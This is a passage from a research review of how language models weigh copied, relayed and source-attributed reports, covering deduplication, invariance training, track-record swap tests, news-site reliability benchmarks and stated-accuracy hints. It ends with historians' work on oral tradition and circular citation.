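A loss of 0.044 is large, since the best possible Brier score in this test with independent reports is 0.133. Following the instruction makes the score about a third worse. Some of the loss comes from using each source's earliest report. If a source reports yes, then no, then no, that source counts as a yes under the instruction. If each source's majority report were counted once instead, the loss would be less than half as large when the reports are independent.

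The instruction helped Haiku 5.5 when dependence was high because the model had been overcounting. It treated three perfect copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, even though it was told that the dependence was complete. Another small model, GPT-6 Luna, had the opposite fault and often just repeated the starting probability. The instruction improved Luna's answers to independent reports by 0.014, even though Luna gave the answer the instruction called for only 22% of the time. All but one of those answers were just the starting probability. Checking how often a model follows the instruction therefore does not show whether the instruction helps.

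Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, explaining that a copy adds nothing, that the value of separate reports from one source depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. The note never made any of the four models worse by more than 0.0002. But when the reports were perfect copies, it helped Haiku 5.5 only about a tenth as much as the count-once instruction did.

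These results suggest that the strongest current models do not count copies as independent witnesses when the copies are labelled. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost the same answer whether an extra report was a verbatim copy or a paraphrase, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro in the news experiment. But they had been told which reports shared a source and given numbers specifying exactly how the errors arose. Web pages provide neither these numbers nor the verbal description of the dependence that replaced most of them in a follow-up. In that follow-up, both models still took the dependence into account, but the share of answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 100% to 32% for Opus 5.5 and 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

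### Removing the copies first

Since some models ignore advice about copies and others overreact to it, a developer could remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulated news stream. A program grouped similar reports and passed on only the earliest one from each group. A judge model then decided which claims to accept, and a small student model trained on those claims. All four judge models they tested accepted fewer copied lies, by 10 to 24 percentage points, and acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points.

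In a more realistic version, they inserted claims into about 15,000 real news articles and ran the detectors on the first 2,500 characters of each. The table shows the share of claims that two of the judges accepted when they saw every report and when they saw one report from each group:

| Type of claim | phi4, every report | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, every report | Llama 3.2, one per group |
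|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, copied word for word | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The figures for word-for-word copies are too favorable, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those groups of articles. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell more than phi4's, since repetition had been leading it to accept true claims as well as false ones.

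To catch the reworded copies, the researchers compared the names, dates and numbers in each pair of reports. The program treated the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and numbers were new. This caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled as independent. But the researchers had told phi4 to keep every name and number. Journalists who work from an agency story usually add a few of their own, and the test caught only 11 of 63 such articles (17%). It also couldn't catch colluding outlets, because they don't copy each other.

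Counting the groups does not replace judging the claim. One rule in the simulation accepted any claim that had reports from two groups. The detector recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it would miss at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. A missed copy looks like a second witness, so the rule accepted 57% of the copied lies. Anyone spreading a lie could raise that figure by making more copies. The rule also rejected the half of true claims that had only one source.

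The student model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. The small difference seems to contradict the idea that repetition in training drives belief, but the student regularly went back over claims it had already accepted, so even a claim reported once came up many times. The experiment therefore doesn't show what forty copies do in ordinary pretraining.

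### Training a model to ignore copies

The third option is to change the model. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. They trained it to give both prompts the probabilities that the original model gave without the repetition. The training examples involved newspapers and individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government report contradicted a report with no source, repetition shifted the original model by 46 points. After training, and with a prompt to consider credibility, the shift was less than 10 points. The preference for the government report mostly remained, falling from 30 points to 22.

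These examples taught the model how to treat a second copy of a report, but not a second independent witness, so a model could do well on them by ignoring all additional reports. Two users sharing one table had a small effect from the start, and training did bring the effect of two users with separate tables closer to it.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models on both halves of the rule with a method they call Latent Quotient Evidence Training. "Quotient" is the mathematical term for treating things as the same when they differ only in ways that don't matter. Here, two collections of reports count as the same if they contain the same original observations, however many times people have relayed those observations.

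Each training example contains a yes-or-no question and reports from sources with known track records. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, a single observation from it multiplies the odds by (c + 1)/(w + 1). A source with seven right and one wrong therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8/2 = 4, like the witnesses in the earlier example, and adds log 4 = 1.39 to the log-odds. A report that only relays another report adds nothing. This gives a correct log-odds, t, for every collection of reports. The model's own log-odds, z, comes from the scores it gives to "YES" and "NO" as the next word.

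Take a report A, some relays of A, and a new observation N from another source. The first of the added losses penalises the model if the relays change its answer:

invariance loss = average of ρ( z(A + relays) − z(A) ).

The function ρ measures the size of an error. It grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones, so that a few bad examples don't dominate the training. The second loss penalises the model if it responds wrongly to the new observation after reading the relays:

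update loss = average of ρ( [z(A + relays + N) − z(A + relays)] − [t(A + N) − t(A)] ).

If N is worth 1.39, the model's log-odds should rise by 1.39 whether it has just read no relays or eight. A model that ignored every new report would have a perfect invariance loss but a bad update loss. The full training objective is

task loss + 4 × invariance loss + 2 × update loss + order loss.

The usual task loss moves the model's probabilities towards the correct ones. The order loss penalises the model if swapping the order of two new observations changes its answer.

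The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 groups of such examples and compared them with copies trained only on the task loss. The table gives the average change in log-odds after eight relays, which should be zero, and the typical error in the response to a new observation:

| Model and training | Change after eight relays | Error on new observations |
|---|---|---|
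| Qwen3-4B, task loss only | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, all four losses | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4-mini, task loss only | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-mini, all four losses | 0.12 | 0.41 |

When models were trained with the task loss alone, eight relays changed the odds by a factor of nearly three, not far short of the effect of a new witness with a likelihood ratio of 4. The extra losses removed about 90% of this effect. Errors on new observations also fell, so the models were not simply ignoring all reports. In the closest comparison, two reports had the same author and stated the same result, but one was a relay and the other a new observation. After ordinary training, the models treated the two reports almost identically. After the full training, the difference in how they treated them was a little over three-quarters of the correct size.

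The method also helped in a simulated conversation where a confident model leads people to repeat its answer, then receives their repetitions as further reports. This is a realistic danger for an assistant that searches a web full of AI-written pages, since some of the pages confirming its answer may be based on an answer it gave earlier.

Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the full method used 13 versions of each example and the comparison used seven. The error on new observations, about 0.4, is still more than a quarter of the value of a good witness.

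The main limitation is that the models never had to discover the lineage. Every prompt stated which earlier report each report came from and whether it was a relay or a new observation. Huang and colleagues treat finding that information as a separate problem. They also wrote a simple calculator that worked out every correct answer from the prompt alone, so a developer who already had the lineage could use a calculator instead of training the model. The training is more useful if it makes a model behave sensibly when the lineage is incomplete or only implied, which they didn't test.

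### Finding the lineage on real claims

None of these studies tested whether a model can work out for itself which web pages depend on one another and then set its confidence accordingly. Metales and colleagues came closest, but they inserted the claims into the articles, and the judges read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim. Metales and colleagues say the remaining test is to use a stream of naturally occurring claims.

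Such a test would need real claims whose origins researchers had traced using evidence withheld from the model, such as agency records or interviews with the writers. Some claims would have one origin and many copies, and others would have several independent reports. Both groups should include true and false claims, so that researchers could compute a Brier score and check that the model wasn't just assigning low probabilities to all widely repeated claims. The claims should also be obscure, since copies have the most influence when the model has no prior belief about a claim.

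Each model would answer under three conditions. In the first, it would read the pages as a search tool returns them, with their addresses and dates. In the second, it would also get the correct lineage. In the third, it would read one page from each origin. A model that did well with the lineage but badly without it would need help finding copies. A model that did badly both with and without the lineage would need training in how to use it. Recognising a shared origin may not be enough. Shao and colleagues cite work on medical evidence by Krishna and colleagues (2026), which found that models gave too much credit to several papers about the same trial even when they could recognise the connection.

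The 63 derivative articles and 100 independent pairs that Metales and colleagues labelled would be a good place to start. A simple program that measures shared five-word phrases gave the derivative pair a higher score than the independent pair 90% of the time, while the comparison of names and numbers did so only about 62% of the time. A language model would have to beat the simple program to be worth using. It could also use clues such as an agency credit at the foot of a page, two newspapers with the same owner, a story that appears an hour after another, or the same misspelt name in both articles.

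## Does knowing that a source is reliable change the answer?

A model that has worked out which reports are independent still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a search also turns up evidence about the sources. The railway inspector's other entries match the company's accident reports, while the tourism site gives wrong dates for half the villages it covers. To use this information, a model has to recognise that the inspector is the better source and then use that judgement in its answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test these two abilities separately and find that many models can name the better source but don't give it any more weight.

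### Swapping two track records

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet, and two observers disagree about which. The prompt lists eight earlier cases for each observer, with one observer right in seven and the other in four. The researchers swapped the two records, kept everything else the same and checked whether the model changed its choice. In a separate conversation, they asked it which observer had the better record.

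The swap effect is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the source with the better record and zero for one that ignores the records. The last column of the table comes from another test, in which two messages agree. It shows how much more often the model accepted their answer when the messages came from two original observations instead of one.

| Model | Named the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
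|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always named the better source, yet swapping the records never changed its choice. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time.

Despite its 99.5% result, Qwen3.8-27B often misread the observers' records. When the two observers had equal records, it recognised this at most 3% of the time, against 99% for GPT-6 Sol. It gave both observers' exact scores in only 36% of cases. But poor counting doesn't explain its choices, because they still didn't change when the researchers added the exact scores to the prompt.

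### Is full reversal good judgement?

Huang and colleagues' formula, (right + 1)/(wrong + 1), gives the better observer a likelihood ratio of 4. It gives the other a ratio of 5/5 = 1, so the other observer's answer is not evidence. If both cabinets are equally likely beforehand, the better observer's answer has an 80% probability of being correct. That answer is always the best guess, so swapping the records should reverse the choice every time, as it did for GPT-6 Sol.

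However, the scenario also includes a trusted record of where the binder was at 10:00, four hours before the time in question. Suppose binders stay put nine times out of ten, and the better observer reports that this one has moved. The odds that it stayed start at 9 to 1, and the report reduces them to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The original cabinet is then the best guess whichever observer has the better record, so a model that never changed its choice would be right. The scenarios don't specify how often things move, and Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for this test.

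A choice between two cabinets also doesn't show how confident the model is. If the cabinets are equally likely at the start, a careful forecaster would make the same choices as a model that just believes whoever has the better record. The forecaster would be 80% confident, and would raise this to 87% if the records were 70 out of 80 and 40 out of 80, because a longer record is better evidence. GPT-6 Sol could have got its perfect score with either method.

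### Good witnesses and separate witnesses

In the table, the models sensitive to track records were not always the ones sensitive to independence. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether two messages had separate origins but very little to the swap of track records, and GPT-6 Sol did the reverse.

The independence test also varied the observers' track records, so that both had been right either seven times out of eight or four times out of eight. Better records raised GPT-5.4's acceptance of the messages by only 10.9 points on average, compared with 94.3 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.4 seems to have counted the observers while giving little weight to their accuracy. That is hard to defend, because two observers who are each right half the time provide no evidence for either of two possible answers, however independent they are.

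GPT-6 Sol's near-zero response to independence is less clearly a mistake. One observer with a ratio of 4 may already be enough to determine the choice, and a second would then raise the correct probability without changing the answer. In a different arrangement, replacing a relayed copy with a new observation moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points. The model can therefore use independence, but a test that records only choices can't show whether it gives independence the right weight.

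### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the information they already had. They added text just before the final question, without adding any new evidence. The table shows the swap effect, in percentage points, for the two larger models:

| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
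| The relevant facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Repeating the facts helped, and arranging them more neatly made no clear further difference. The rule had the largest effect. The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the current evidence, and when the events happened, and not to treat repeated reports as separate confirmation.

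The extra text added no evidence, so a model that changed its choice in response must have been wrong either before or after. The experiment can't show which, because the swap has no correct answer. The rule also named the information that the test measures, so the rise shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but not that they give each source the right weight.

Making one kind of information more prominent can weaken the effect of another. Restating the facts in prose made both models about 14 points less responsive to a second independent observation. Adding the rule to the organised facts made them more responsive to the second observation than they were originally. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, never had a swap effect above 0.6 points, though the rule made it more responsive to independence. When the prompt contained a trusted check of the binder's final location, all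 three models still answered correctly every time, so the extra text did not reduce accuracy in these easy cases.

### Real news sites

These scenarios give the model each source's record. On the web, a model usually has to rely on what it already knows about an outlet. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tests this with the Learn2Discern benchmark, which uses 132 real news sites that vary in popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combine several existing sets of ratings.

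The model first answers a numerical question, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. The researchers then tell it that one of the news sites gave a particular figure, and ask for a new answer. They produce the figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. How much the model's answer changes shows how much weight it gave the claim. The researchers ran almost 670,000 of these trials on 13 models.

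The rank correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was about 0.03, where 1 would mean that models always moved further for more reliable sites. For popularity it was 0.07, which is still tiny. In a fairer comparison, which held the question and the size of the error fixed, models moved further for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

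A further experiment suggests why. The researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability before giving a new answer. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models misjudged many sites. The change in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also made only partial use of those ratings. The 0.46 may overstate that use, because a model that finds a claim implausible may both rate the site low and keep its original answer. Asking for the rating raised the correlation between the change in answers and published reliability from about 0.03 to 0.089.

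These results are already somewhat dated. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards accurate figures but no better at favouring reliable sites. This weakness may remain despite GPT-6 Sol's perfect swap score, because a model can use a track record given in its prompt without knowing how reliable a local newspaper has been. It would have to learn that in training, if it learns it at all.

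The researchers also invented every attribution, which may have affected the results, since a model might reasonably doubt that a news site ever reported a figure three times too high. But the results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the attribution.

### Familiar types of source

Models respond more clearly to broad types of source than to the reliability of particular outlets. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, where two tables of facts disagreed, 11 of 13 open models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, which fits the finding about popular news sites. An academic title had only a weak effect.

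All these sources were fictional and had no track record, so the ranking reflects the models' priors about each type of source. Those priors are a reasonable starting point, but reliability also depends on the claim. A civil registry is a good source for a date of birth but a poor one for whether a footbridge fell. Repeating the weaker source's table could also reverse the preference.

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not always predict what it will do. Schuster and colleagues compared each model's direct credibility judgements with its choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question showed a stronger preference in the same direction than the model's choices did, but in 38 it showed a significant preference in the opposite direction.

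Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o correct evidence from either a reputable source or an anonymous one. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable source, but their accuracy didn't always rise.

### Dubious sources with no rival

The benchmark by Ahdritz and Kleiman shows that a model's use of source quality depends heavily on the task. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had a language model write about them in the style of sites such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and a fan fiction archive. They gave each document a web address and told the tested models in the prompt to disregard untrustworthy documents.

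In one task, the only relevant document was a dubious one, such as a fan fiction story that mentions an agency's budget, and the right response was "I don't know". In another, a reliable document gave a different figure. In the last, the model wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, each with its own details. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, where there was one, came from Britannica:

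| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica's figure over the story's, so it could recognise the better source and use it. But when the story gave the only figure, o3 repeated it almost every time. It used source quality to choose between answers, but not to decide whether any answer was good enough.

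Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes assessed how reliable a source was and then didn't act on that assessment. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the story. In another, it wrote that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than a conflicting one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know".

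The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scoring is strict. A historian could report the figure and add that it comes from a work of fiction, which would be more useful than saying nothing. For an obscure claim like the date of the Tarnholt flood, though, there is usually no competing claim. An assistant searching for the date may find only pages copied from one blog, and a model that discounts the blog only when something contradicts it would repeat the date.

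### Advice with a stated accuracy

Stating a source's accuracy as a number removes any doubt about its reputation. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with a note that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched to that option after answering correctly without the note:

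| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B barely responded to the number. GPT-5.4 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models also barely responded to the swapped records, so the two studies support each other despite their different designs.

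Gemma may have the best judgement of the models, even though it looks the most gullible in the last column. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly is 81 times as likely to name a given option when that option is correct as when it is wrong. The models answered only 43–59% of the questions correctly on their own, so such a source would be right much more often than they were. Switching counts against a model here only because the researchers made every note wrong, and Ravikiran and Vohra don't claim that deferring was irrational. They also turned off extended reasoning where they could, which may have made the models easier to sway.

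A source's title strongly influenced the same models. They switched answers 41.1% of the time when the note attributed the wrong answer to "a subject expert" and 12.5% of the time when the note attributed it to most people who had seen the question.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared stated accuracies with the correct response. Their questions have four options. A source that is right with probability r, and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, should change the log-odds of the option it names by

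log[3r/(1 − r)].

At 25% accuracy the source is only guessing, so the change should be zero. Below 25% the change should be negative, and a source that is never right rules out its option.

Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the option the source named at all nine stated accuracies from 0% to 100%, even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. The shift towards that option should grow by 5.89 as the stated accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, but it grew by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

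Other hints had a similar effect. A suggestion from the user's dog raised the log-odds by at least 2, multiplying the odds by seven or more, and one of Qwen's reasoning traces included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44. The models could use a hint as evidence against an answer, since they moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, but they did not use a low accuracy figure this way.

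One possible cause is training that rewards a model for agreeing with hints. When Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model with equal rewards for following an informative source and a worthless one, it began to follow the worthless source too. Such training could therefore produce the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and GPT-6 Sol's results suggest that the best models would do much better.

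### A good record on another subject

Bloch trusted a doctor more about the patient than about the furniture. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests whether models similarly limit how much a track record on one subject counts on another. Two informants in a fictional village predict each week whether the river will rise or fall to a given level. Over twenty weeks, one is right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorses explanations for other events in the village, such as a fever blamed on either the goat pens or spirits at the burial ground. Six models rated each explanation's likelihood from 0 to 100.

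For new river forecasts, every model gave more credence to the better forecaster's claim, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. The correct gap is about 36 points if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. Five of the models also gave the better forecaster more credence on natural causes, such as the goat pens, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. On spiritual causes, the same five models had gaps between −0.1 and 5.8 points.

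Spiritual explanations started near zero, so the endorsements may have had little room to make a difference. To check this, the researcher asked the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting point for spiritual explanations to between 26 and 63 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 still had gaps of only 5 to 9 points for spiritual causes, compared with about 25 for natural ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the difference between natural and spiritual causes disappeared.

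Even when models restrict a forecaster's record to natural events, they may still apply it too broadly. Predicting a river doesn't require any knowledge of fevers, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster as much extra credence about hidden natural causes as about the river itself. By Bloch's standard, both models misjudged which subjects the record bears on. A good record could still be weak evidence of general carefulness, so the right gap for the goat pens is probably above zero, though nobody knows by how much.

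The forecaster's account of the method also mattered. In the original version, every model gave the better forecaster less extra credence about natural causes when the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post. This is reasonable, since someone who can't explain a success is less likely to repeat it elsewhere. When Sonnet answered as a resident of the village with spirits, the river spirit account raised the extra credence it gave the better forecaster about spiritual causes from 2 points to 21. Sonnet's answers seem to have depended on whether the record was relevant to the claim, as Bloch would have wanted. None of the other models' answers clearly did.

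### Tests with a known correct weight

Most of these experiments can show that a model's answer changed, but not whether it changed enough. To tell, researchers need tasks where they can calculate the correct weight, as Guo and colleagues did for stated accuracies and Shao and colleagues did for dependent reports. Huang and colleagues did this for track records and relayed reports together, but only with two small models that they had trained on such examples.

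*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how firmly a model holds an answer. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads k times in n tosses, and every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 50%, but another head raises the estimate to 60% in the first case and only 51% in the second. The researchers therefore show a model some evidence, add 16 new tosses and measure how far its estimate moves. If a is the influence of the old proportion of heads on the final estimate and S is the influence of the new one, the model gives the old evidence as much weight as 16a/S tosses.

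An ideal reasoner would count 64 old tosses as 64 tosses. Nine open models gave them the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the prompt listed every toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 tosses for both formats. This may also explain why restating the facts helped the Qwen models use a track record.

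The method could measure how much weight a model gives a reliable source's word, counted in independent observations. Li and colleagues include prompts in which a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55% reports the coin's bias. The question needs careful wording, because in one comparison no new evidence moved the model's answer away from a reported figure. When the model was asked a different question with the same correct answer, it gave the figure as much weight as 54 tosses.

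A simple extension of the swap test would combine the historians' two concerns. One observer, who has been right seven times out of eight, reports that the binder is in the upper cabinet. Two others, who have each been right six times out of eight, report that it is in the lower one. With no other information, the first observer has a ratio of 4 and each of the others has a ratio of 7/3. If the two are independent, their ratios multiply to 5.4, so the upper cabinet has a probability of 42%. If one copied the other, their reports count as one and the probability is 63%.

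A model that always believes the source with the best record would choose the upper cabinet both times, and one that counts reports would choose the lower cabinet both times. Only a model that considers both track records and independence would change its choice, and its stated probabilities would show whether it had weighed them correctly. Researchers could run the test first with the records in the prompt and then with real outlets whose records the model has to know or look up.

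## Does retelling make a claim less reliable, and can a model tell?

A good observer's account can change before it reaches the reader. By the time the schoolteacher's account of the Tarnholt footbridge reaches a web page, it may have passed through a niece, a parish newsletter and a local history site. Historians therefore prefer sources with high proximity, meaning sources close to the event in time and place, with few retellings in between. They also watch for accretion, in which a story gains detail as people retell it.

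A short calculation shows what retelling can cost. A witness who gives the right one of two possible years 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4. If each person who passes the story on swaps the years by mistake 5% of the time, then after n retellings the reported year is right with probability

½ [1 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ].

That is 77% after one retelling, about 60% after ten and 54% after twenty, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 3.3, then 1.5, then 1.2. But someone who copies and pastes the sentence almost never swaps the years, so the ratio would stay near 4 even after forty copies. How much reliability is lost depends on how often each step introduces a mistake, which varies with who is retelling the story and how.

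### Retelling among people

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments in *Remembering* (1932). In repeated reproduction, one person recalls the same text repeatedly over weeks or months. In serial reproduction, each person retells the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale of about 330 words. The retold versions became shorter and more conventional, and "canoes" became "boats". According to LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett's studies*, Bartlett thought such stories were hard to remember because they did not fit people's expectations of how stories should go.

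Partial replications of the first method failed for decades. But Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that distortions grew with time. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two methods directly, using lists of words. Recall held steady when the same person repeated a list but fell markedly when the list passed from person to person.

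Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied rumours in the same way in the 1940s. One person described a picture to a second, who had not seen it and described it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, a loss of roughly a fifth at each step. Allport and Postman called this levelling. The details that remained became more prominent (sharpening), and people altered them to fit what they expected (assimilation). In one picture, a white man holding a razor argues with a black man on a subway train. In more than half the chains, somebody eventually said the black man was holding the razor.

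The retold rumours were shorter than the originals, and the worst error was a change to a detail that remained. These results don't fit the idea that legends only grow. They also mean that a short, plain account isn't necessarily close to the event.

Some stories also survive retelling well. In *The serial reproduction of an urban myth*, people passed on the tale of the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a passenger who turns out to be a ghost. After five retellings, it was better preserved than "The War of the Ghosts", and people recalled it better for a strict audience than for a lenient one. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett never held that remembering is always inaccurate, although textbooks often credit him with that view.

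People seem to push a text towards what they expect. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) reports a large online game of telephone with 2,999 recorded utterances. The researchers used language models to score how probable each sentence was. By the end of the game, the variance in these scores fell to less than a quarter of its initial value under nearly every model.

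A strange detail that has survived many retellings is therefore more likely to be original than a conventional one. Manuscript editors reason this way when they prefer the harder of two readings, such as Terence's *raptio* over the familiar *ratio*. The rule doesn't help with the footbridge, because 1911 is no stranger than 1912.

### Two generations

Historians have argued about how long a true story can last by word of mouth. In a lecture series of 1960–61, the Oxford classicist A. N. Sherwin-White tested this on Herodotus, who wrote in the fifth century BC. Herodotus knew that tyranny in Athens had lasted another four years after Harmodius and Aristogeiton killed Hipparchus in 514 BC. He wrote more than two generations after the killing, and Athenians liked to believe that it had freed their city. From such cases Sherwin-White concluded that two generations, about seventy years, are "too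 short a span" for myth to prevail over the historical core of an oral tradition. Since the Gospels date from within seventy years of Jesus's death, he thought historians could still write an account of Jesus's mission.

Christian apologists gave this rule great weight. Komarnitsky (2013), in *Myth Growth Rates and the Gospels*, quotes the philosopher William Lane Craig, who says the gap between Jesus's death and the Gospels is too short for the legend hypothesis, and the writer Lee Strobel, who says the argument clinched his conversion. Strobel exaggerates both the rule and the work behind it. Sherwin-White made his case in the last seven pages of a book mainly about Roman law, which Strobel calls a "famous study" that "meticulously examined" the growth of legends. Strobel also writes that two generations are too short for legend to develop and wipe out the factual core, but Sherwin-White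 accepted that legends can develop very fast and claimed only that the facts survive beside them.

The main counterexample is Alexander the Great. Peter Brunt, a colleague of Sherwin-White's, pointed out that myths multiplied around Alexander while people who had known him were still alive. Sherwin-White replied that the facts had survived in two neglected sources, Ptolemy and Aristobulus, which Arrian used for his history about four centuries later. The *Alexander Romance*, however, is largely fable. The classicist Richard Stoneman thinks someone wrote it within a generation or two of Alexander's death, though others put it centuries later. If Stoneman is right, one branch of the tradition became mostly legend within a generation or two, even though another preserved the facts.

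Komarnitsky adds that all of Sherwin-White's examples are kings, generals, politicians and other public figures, whom both friends and enemies remembered. Few people outside Jesus's following had any reason to remember him. Carrier objects that one vague lecture is weak support for such a strong claim. Both men are critics of the apologists, but classicists didn't embrace the rule either. Komarnitsky found seven reviews from the 1960s that discussed it, two of them supportive.

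The rule is also hard to test, because historians can confirm that the core of a story survived only if they have a better source to compare it with, as they do for Alexander. Stories without such a source drop out of the sample, but they are the ones for which the rule would be most useful. Brunt asked how historians could separate what is original in the Gospels from later additions when the Gospels are almost the only evidence for how the tradition changed. Meggitt, in *Popular Mythology in the Early Roman Empire*, notes that scholars often presume they can remove the additions and find a core underneath.

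A claim's distance from its source should be measured in retellings rather than years. Arrian wrote four hundred years after Alexander but worked from the texts of men who had campaigned with him. A story that passes through twenty speakers in twenty years has been retold many more times.

In a passage Komarnitsky quotes, Jan Vansina, a historian who studied oral traditions in Africa, argues that two informants from one community are seldom independent, because stories circulate among them constantly and "feedback and contamination is the norm". He applied this to all four Gospels. In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), Vansina also described a "floating gap". Communities often say much about recent times and their origins but little about the period between, and the gap moves forward as generations pass. Rich detail about a distant event is therefore not evidence that the account comes from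 a record.

### From one page to apparent consensus

On the web, a false claim can acquire respectable sources within a few years. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the Brazilian aardvark. He had made the name up and gave no source. British newspapers began to use it, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them, the *Telegraph*, as evidence. A reader who checked the footnote would have found a national newspaper supporting the encyclopedia, though each relied on the other. The *New Yorker* traced the circular sourcing in 2014. Unlike a wrong date for a flood, the claim had by then become partly true through repetition, because people really were using the name.

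Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every edit, so anyone can see that the name was added to the article before the newspapers printed it. A model given only the current article gets the footnote without the order of events.

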